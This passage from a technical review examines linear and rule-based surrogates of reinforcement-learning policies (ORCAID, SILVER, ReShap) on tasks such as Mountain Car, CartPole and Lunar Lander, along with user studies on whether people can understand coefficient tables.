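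Within each leaf, the method drops features whose coefficients are tiny or whose removal hardly raises the error. Since it has rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, a small coefficient means a small effect. Finally, it merges adjacent regions if one formula fits both about as well as two separate formulas. Unlike the Voronoi method, it merges regions with the same action even if their first formulas looked different.

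For Mountain Car, this left two rules:

F = 0.8x + 0.4 in one region, and F = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other.

According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, the two rules perform as well as the original network. With x and v between 0 and 1, the first formula always pushes right and the second always pushes left. The −0.5 only makes the leftward push a little weaker when the car is rolling left quickly. As with the 32 cells, the pumping comes from switching between the two pushes, although this network was trained with a different algorithm. Neither rule has a positive coefficient on velocity, so a reader who expects pumping to require one might wrongly conclude that the policy cannot work.

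The surrogate has a total size of 16, counting the weights in the hyperplanes, the coefficients in the formulas, and each use of a hyperplane to define a region. The hyperplanes have five weights in total, which a reader has to understand to know when the car changes direction.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks, including Lunar Lander, Reacher, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared it with ordinary decision trees, which have a fixed action at each leaf, and with two established rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit. ORCAID kept at least as much of the network's return as the other methods on every task except HalfCheetah, where Cubist was slightly ahead by a margin that could be chance. Cubist also came closest to ORCAID in fidelity, but it needed larger models on every task. The decision trees and RuleFit sometimes kept less than 75% of the network's return.

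### Using the rules to improve the network

A surrogate can also help find a network's weaknesses. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored ORCAID's regions by reversing the sign of one or more features in the hyperplanes. Whenever the body entered a mirrored region, they replaced the network's action with the one given by the original region's linear formula. If the return rose significantly, the network had been acting suboptimally there.

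Each search tried 50 random choices of regions and features. The searches found an improvement 61% of the time on Swimmer, 38% on an inverted double pendulum, 14% on HalfCheetah, and never on Reacher. The best gains on the first three tasks were between 2.9% and 5.0%. These are the best of many attempts, so a fresh test would probably show somewhat smaller gains. Plain decision trees found improvements on HalfCheetah more often than ORCAID's rules did, 19% of the time.

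Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that one of the Swimmer improvements arose because the network had not fully learned the body's symmetry. The test does not establish this. Mirroring a swimmer changes the sign of all its joint angles, turning rates and torques together, but the test reversed only one angle in the hyperplane and kept the torques. The gain shows that the network's actions in that region could be better, though the cause may be unrelated to symmetry.

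Their interpretation of the formulas also looks doubtful. They describe one Swimmer region as a power stroke with positive torques and the other as a recovery stroke with negative ones. But the sign of a torque depends on the sum of all the terms in its formula. When every feature is in the middle of its range, which is close to the border between the regions, the first torque is about −0.5 under the power-stroke formula and 0.35 under the recovery formula, the opposite of the signs they describe.

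### Shapley values and the choice between two actions

Many policies choose from a short list of actions instead of setting a force. One way to obtain coefficients for such a policy starts from Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to the action in a particular state. The calculation reveals the state's features one at a time. At each stage, the prediction is the network's average action over all states that share the values revealed so far. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

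Take the network that always uses full power in the direction of motion, with the car rolling right. The prediction is 0 before anything is known and 1 once the velocity is known, whether or not the position is also known. Suppose cars at this position are usually rolling right, so that position alone gives a prediction of 0.4. Revealing velocity then adds 1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.8. Revealing position adds 0.4 if first and nothing if second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The network ignores position, but position gets a fifth of the credit because it helps to predict the velocity.

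*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) sets out a general theory of Shapley values for learned policies and argues that earlier uses were incorrect or incomplete. Calculating the values takes a lot of computation because each added feature doubles the number of sets of known features. HalfCheetah's 17 features give 131,072 sets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the amount of computation as an obstacle and propose a faster approximation.

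Shapley values explain one state at a time. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced a method, now known as SILVER, that turns them into a rule for all states. It groups the recorded states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions, then looks for states about midway between two clusters, where the network should be undecided. A linear formula fitted to these states serves as the boundary between the two actions.

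For one CartPole network, the resulting rule is to push the cart right when

0.5x + 0.687ẋ + 1.09θ + θ̇ + 0.018 > 0

and left otherwise. These coefficients do not determine how hard the cart pushes, because in CartPole the force always has the same size. Doubling all five numbers would leave every action unchanged. Only the signs and ratios matter, and they show what tips the choice. For example, a cart speed of 1 metre per second tips it towards the right as much as a lean of 0.63 radians does.

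All four coefficients are positive, as they had to be for the cart in the worked example to be stable. Li and colleagues found the same signs for networks trained with two other algorithms. The surrogates that *ReShap* fitted directly to the actions of three CartPole networks also have these signs. This agreement suggests that the signs come from the physics of the task, not the fitting method. Each of the three SILVER rules earned the maximum return in 10 test episodes.

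The Mountain Car boundaries are less consistent. One network's rule is to push left when 0.013x + 0.0033 is greater than v, and right otherwise. At x = −0.5, the car pushes left if it is rolling left faster than about 0.003, so it almost always pushes in its direction of motion, as it should. But the expressions printed for the other two networks, 0.35x − v − 0.3 and 0.003x − v − 0.12, are negative for every position and velocity the task allows, so a car following them would always push right and never leave the valley. Li and colleagues report that these two policies did better than the networks they came from, so the printed formulas can hardly be the ones they tested.

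### Lunar Lander and the numbering of the engines

With more than two actions, a state halfway between two clusters may also be close to a third, so the distances no longer show which action the network would take. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, therefore ran the network at each boundary point to get its action. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent had nine actions, which gave 36 boundary points, one for each pair of clusters. That is very little data for a model with 16 features. ReShap drops the boundary points and fits its surrogates to every recorded state and action. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe the network, and they don't affect the surrogate's coefficients.

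ReShap's linear formulas for Lunar Lander look easy to read because the features are physical quantities. The four actions are 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. For a network trained with PPO, the formula is

f = 1.81 − 0.03x − 0.58y − 0.68v_x − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.54c_L − 1.12c_R,

where x and y give the position, v_x and v_y the velocity, θ the tilt and ω its rate of change, and c_L and c_R are 1 when the left or right leg touches the ground. The surrogate rounds f to the nearest whole number and takes that action.

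A lander that falls faster should fire its main engine, but the large coefficient on vertical velocity can make the surrogate fire the right engine instead. Suppose the lander is upright at a height of 0.5, directly above the pad and moving straight down. At a falling speed of 0.2, f is about 2.1 and the surrogate fires the main engine. At a speed of 0.5, f is about 2.9 and it fires the right engine. The surrogate switches because the right engine has the next action number, not because landing requires it.

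Fitting a line to action numbers treats the actions as quantities on a scale, with the right engine counting as more than the main engine. If the task had numbered its engines differently, a line fitted to the same network would have had different coefficients. A large coefficient here means only that the feature raises or lowers the action number, and the same coefficient can favour the main engine in one state and the right engine in another. CartPole does not have this problem because it has only two actions.

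Logistic regression gives each action its own score, as SMoSE's selector does with its experts. In one state that ReShap works through, the scores are −1.93 for no engine, 0.82 for the left engine, 0.50 for the main engine and 0.62 for the right engine. The left engine is chosen because its score is the highest, 0.2 above the right engine's. Only the differences between these two engines' coefficients show which changes in the state would switch the choice to the right engine.

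The table shows how much of each network's return the three kinds of surrogate kept on Lunar Lander.

| Network trained with | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −258% | 99% | 82% |
| A2C | −599% | 45% | 55% |
| DQN | −1,471% | 198% | 46% |

The negative numbers mean that the lander crashed. The A2C and DQN networks flew it less well, and dividing by their lower returns makes the percentages more extreme. In Road Runner, a video game with 18 actions, linear regression kept almost none of the return, while the other two surrogates kept at least 90%. The A2C networks in both video games took the same action at every step, so even a poor surrogate could get a perfect score.

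### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

Ordinary fitting treats all errors alike. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* uses the advantage function to distinguish errors that matter to the task from those that don't. The advantage of an action in a given state is the expected return if the network takes that action once and then follows its policy, minus the expected return if it follows its policy from the start. A surrogate can choose any action in states where all the advantages are near zero, but it has to choose the right one where one action is far better than the rest.

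The method trains a set of linear scores, one per action, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Training raises

average advantage − η · (difference from the network's probabilities)²,

where η sets how strongly the surrogate has to imitate the network. Suppose that a linear policy can match the network in only one of two equally common states, and that a mistake costs 0.1 points in the first and 10 in the second. Plain imitation has no reason to prefer either, but the advantage term favours the second. The method also works from a fixed set of recordings, so it does not need to keep asking the network for its action in new states.

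The inverted pendulum test used 100 numbered actions whose forces followed two full cycles of a sine wave, so nearly every force appeared about four times under different numbers. Plain imitation penalises the surrogate for picking a different number with the same force, but the advantage term does not. Adding this term raised the average return and reduced its variation. On Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, plain imitation did just as well.

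The same method found a simple rule in a policy for trading a financial asset. The original policy used many features, and a standard measure of importance rated most of them highly. The two coefficients that stood out in the linear surrogate were on the amounts other traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best current prices. These coefficients were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the surrogate responded to the difference between the two amounts. It bought when demand exceeded supply and bet on a falling price when supply was greater. The surrogate's profits were reasonably close to the original's, but only in a simulation without trading costs, which matter a great deal to a strategy that trades so often.

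### Close imitations that fail

Each action changes the next state, so a surrogate's small errors can lead it into states where it makes larger ones. Suppose the surrogate's error moves the state by 0.01 at every step. If the closed loop shrinks any deviation by 10% per step, the state stays within 0.1 of where it should be. If deviations grow by 2% per step, the same error adds up to about 26 after 200 steps. The surrogate would look equally accurate in both cases on recordings of the network, because each recorded state comes from the network's own actions.

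The theory behind the advantage method includes a worst-case version of this. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes each later step count for slightly less, the possible loss of return includes the term

γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · (largest difference in action probabilities)².

For a typical γ of 0.99, the factor in front is 495,000. A difference of 0.01 then allows a loss of about 50, when the highest possible return is 100. Real losses are usually much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee a small loss even when the match is close.

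Dropping weak features carries the same risk, as the cart in the worked example showed when it lost its small velocity coefficient. ORCAID judges a feature by its coefficient and by the error in predicting actions, and neither measures stability. It guards against this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The surrogate controls the body, the network supplies the action it would take in each state, and the states where the two actions differ most go into the training data. This repeats until the return stops improving. The surrogate can thus learn to recover from its own mistakes, which the network's recordings do not contain.

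DAgger may be one reason ORCAID did well where a simpler form of imitation failed. When Wabartha and Pineau trained small networks to imitate a policy for their simulated cheetah, the training error fell but the return stayed near 100 or below, compared with about 800 for larger networks trained directly on the task. On HalfCheetah, which has a similar body, ORCAID's rules did far better than plain decision trees, even though the trees also used DAgger. The two experiments used different networks, simulators and surrogates, so they do not isolate the cause. They do show that a low training error does not guarantee a high return, and that imitating a fast gait can work.

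A surrogate with higher fidelity can have a lower return. On Lunar Lander, ReShap's decision tree agreed with the DQN network in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree achieved 46% of the network's return and logistic regression 198%. The 5-point difference in agreement matters less than where the disagreements occur, since firing the wrong engine just above the ground lowers the return far more than doing so high up.

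With a return of 198%, the logistic regression surrogate lands better than the network and behaves very differently from it. Its coefficients therefore cannot explain why the network lands badly. ReShap treats return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement. For explaining the network, fidelity should come first, measured in the states where a different action would change the outcome.

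## Experiments on whether coefficient tables can be understood

A linear formula explains a controller only if a person can understand its coefficients. Understanding could mean predicting the controller's next action, predicting how the machine will move over the following seconds, or spotting a fault before it does damage. Most studies test only whether people can predict the next action, or ask them how understandable a controller seems.

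A reader can have one of these abilities and lack another. For the cart in the worked example, anyone with a calculator can compute the force in any state from the four coefficients, but may not realise that the cart becomes unstable without the small velocity term.

### A computer's effort in place of a person's

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) used computer measurements instead. It used the time a computer needs to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

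These measures would be misleading on ordinary code, where a single command can multiply a whole table of coefficients. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into a plain Python program that writes out every operation and runs them one after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when their sizes were very different.

One of the unfolded linear policies controls the car in the version of Mountain Car where the only actions are pushing left, coasting and pushing right. It computes a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v, then takes the action with the highest score.

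| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Coast | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

For a car at rest at x = −0.5, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the controller pushes the car right. Working this out takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. To find out whether the car ever leaves the valley, a reader would have to repeat the calculation at every step and work out the car's motion in between.

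Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to trained neural networks on 16 tasks, including Lunar Lander, HalfCheetah and several video games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks.

A linear policy uses all its coefficients for every action, so its computing time grows with its size. A decision tree follows only one path for each action. A balanced tree with 64 leaves reaches an action in six comparisons, but a person must read 63 questions to know the whole policy. Trees therefore looked easier to understand than networks when Kohler and colleagues measured computing time, but when they measured size, a network could look easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

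No type of policy gave the best balance of return and simplicity on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong, so linear policies came first on neither. On Lunar Lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without lowering the return, and on Pong only fairly simple policies succeeded. The number of features was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute.

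Kohler and colleagues support their measures by noting that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. This is a fairly weak check, since many measures would put a short tree ahead of a network. Most people also find it much harder to multiply 22.592 by 0.013 than to see which of two numbers is larger, whereas a computer does both about equally easily.

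The measures also don't reflect what the coefficients mean. In the hip and knee example, the rules h + 2k and 4h − 4k would get nearly the same scores for time and size, although they produce very different responses to a push. Kohler and colleagues also tried adding up the computing time over a whole episode. This total includes the work of finding every action but not the work of predicting how the body responds.

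*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* tested people directly on this kind of calculation.

This 2019 study asked people to work out a model's output and answer questions about how changing the inputs would affect it. They did best with decision trees but could also handle logistic regression, which is built on a weighted sum. They consistently failed with the largest neural networks, which suggests that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. The study could not determine whether the number of operations or the network's structure caused the difficulty.

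If the limit also holds for linear controllers, the seven operations in the worked cart example and the roughly 66 in a linear Hopper are well within it. A linear HalfCheetah needs about 204 operations.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on Kohler and colleagues' benchmark by also counting a tree's leaves. Its pruning method cuts a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. Only controlled user studies can confirm that such pruning helps people, according to the paper.

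### Nineteen practitioners rate four Pong policies

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four policies for Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The policies were a set of polynomial formulas, a very long list of if-then rules, a set of nine weighted logic rules, and a short Python program produced by their own method, INTERPRETER.

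The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four points: whether they could tell how much each feature mattered, whether they could follow how the policy chose an action, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. The Python program came first on all four, followed by the logic rules.

These ratings measure impressions. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they were not asked anything with a right answer, such as which way the paddle would move next. They also had to give their names, which may have led them to give higher ratings to a policy they suspected was the authors' own.

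The study also provides little evidence about linear controllers. The formula policy took weighted sums of positions from the last four observations, with up to about 20 terms each, raised them to powers such as 2 and 3, and combined the results into a score for each action. A low rating could be due to the powers, the formula's length or the repeated observations. The winning program also contains weighted sums, but very short ones, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's.

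The program that participants trusted most also had a known fault. One of its six tests uses the opponent's height where it should use the ball's. In normal play the two heights are 99.9% correlated, so the mistake does no harm, but it lowers the score if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues corrected that test, the program played about equally well in both versions of the game.

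They knew from earlier work that Pong policies tend to make this mistake, so the repair shows that experts can find a fault in a readable policy when they know what to look for. The questionnaire did not ask the 19 participants whether they had noticed it.

In a linear controller, the same fault would appear in the coefficient table as a weight on the opponent's height. The Digit robot's stray link from torso pitch to sideways steps was visible in this way. A reader who knows which features should matter can find such errors without predicting any motion. A wrong sign on the cart's velocity is harder to spot because the reader has to know the physics to tell which sign is correct.

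### Language models as judges

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to judge ORCAID's linear rules and left tests with human readers for future work. Each model received a description of the task and the full text of two surrogates. It scored both from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and then chose the better one.

ORCAID won every verdict against decision trees on seven of the nine tasks, and half of the verdicts on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Mountain Car, for example, ORCAID averaged 4.3 points and the tree averaged 2.1. ORCAID also won every verdict against Cubist's rules except on Hopper, where the two tied.

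The procedure may have favoured ORCAID. ORCAID was always labelled "Model A" and its competitor "Model B", and the paper reports no test with the order reversed, so a tendency to prefer the first model would have raised ORCAID's scores. Smaller models also have an advantage on several questions, such as whether the number of regions is minimal and whether there are too many parameters. In the pendulum example, ORCAID had four regions, while the tree ran to more than 200 lines. The verdicts therefore partly repeat the size comparison they were meant to supplement.

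The larger problem is that the experiment never tested whether the judges understood either controller. One judge described ORCAID's pendulum strategy as "clear, sound, and physically motivated" without having to predict a torque or name a state in which the pendulum would fall. Even if a language model passed such a test, the result would show only that the text contained enough information, not that a person could use it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that agreement with human judgments still has to be established.

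### Apartment prices with visible coefficients

The most detailed evidence on whether people can understand linear coefficients comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who used a linear formula to help them estimate what apartments in New York had sold for.

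In the first experiment, some people got predictions from a formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others from one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and half saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups with a formula came mainly from how the formula looked.

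After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the formula would predict for each new apartment. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two coefficients guessed the formula's output best, and people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The second experiment gave the same result.

People who saw the two coefficients of the two-feature formula did not follow it more closely than people who used the eight-feature formula without seeing its coefficients, although following the formula would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, those who saw the two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in their formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People's stated confidence can therefore differ from their behaviour, which is another reason for caution about the Pong ratings.

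To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they are of little use in such a small home. The table shows how well people who could see the coefficients corrected this overpricing, compared with people who could not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Correction with coefficients visible |
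|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first estimated every price without the formula | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two features only; half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a message pointing out the combination removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people may also have stayed too close to their own guess of the formula's output. That guess was more accurate, and therefore higher, when they could see the coefficients.

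The researchers themselves found the fault by reading the coefficients. They saw that the formula assigned a high value to each additional bathroom and chose apartments that would expose this. The coefficients helped them because they were looking for a weakness, but hindered people who were busy estimating prices.

### From apartments to moving bodies

The results on guessing the formula's output probably apply best to controllers, since a controller's next action is also a weighted sum. If eight coefficients are too many for people making quick estimates, so are the 102 in a linear HalfCheetah controller, but an engineer with a calculator and plenty of time would do better. The participants were members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts or other tasks might give different results.

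The results on noticing mistakes are harder to apply to controllers. Anyone who knows apartments can recognise a single absurd price, but a controller can fail even though each of its actions looks reasonable. In the worked cart example, removing the velocity term makes the system unstable, yet it changes the force by only 0.2 newtons at a speed of half a metre per second. A warning about unusual states would not help much, because the instability begins in ordinary ones.

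Experts can also make mistakes about behaviour over time, as happened with the position coefficient in the online pendulum tutorial and B0's velocity coefficient in Wabartha and Pineau's paper. These are only individual cases, but the people involved knew the subject and could see the coefficients.

Other studies of learned policies have mostly tested decision trees. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which people found tree policies more interpretable than a neural network. *ReShap* includes four questions in which people see a decision tree and the values of three features, and it records their answers, response times and trust in the tree. Paleja and colleagues designed a driving study that compares a tree, a written paragraph and a neural network by accuracy, time and ratings. An earlier paper on the same kind of tree, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing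 Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), warns that even a single continuous output, such as a steering angle, may mean little to users without further processing.

None of these studies reports asking people to predict a failure from a table of coefficients for a swing-up or a gait. The cart from the worked example would make a simple first test. Engineers could compare two tables that differ only in the velocity coefficient (0.4 or −0.4) and predict which cart will still have its pole up after several minutes. Some would get only the tables, some would also get the equations of motion, and some would watch a ten-second video instead. Their answers could be checked against the stability conditions, and guessing would be right half the time.

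The researchers could ask participants to predict whether a simulated running or hopping body will recover from a push, and then push it. ORCAID comes with a program that would suit this test. Its sliders set the body's position and speed, and the program shows which region applies, the formula for that region and the resulting action. Comparing people who use the sliders with people who have only the printed formulas would show whether trying out states helps them foresee a fall.
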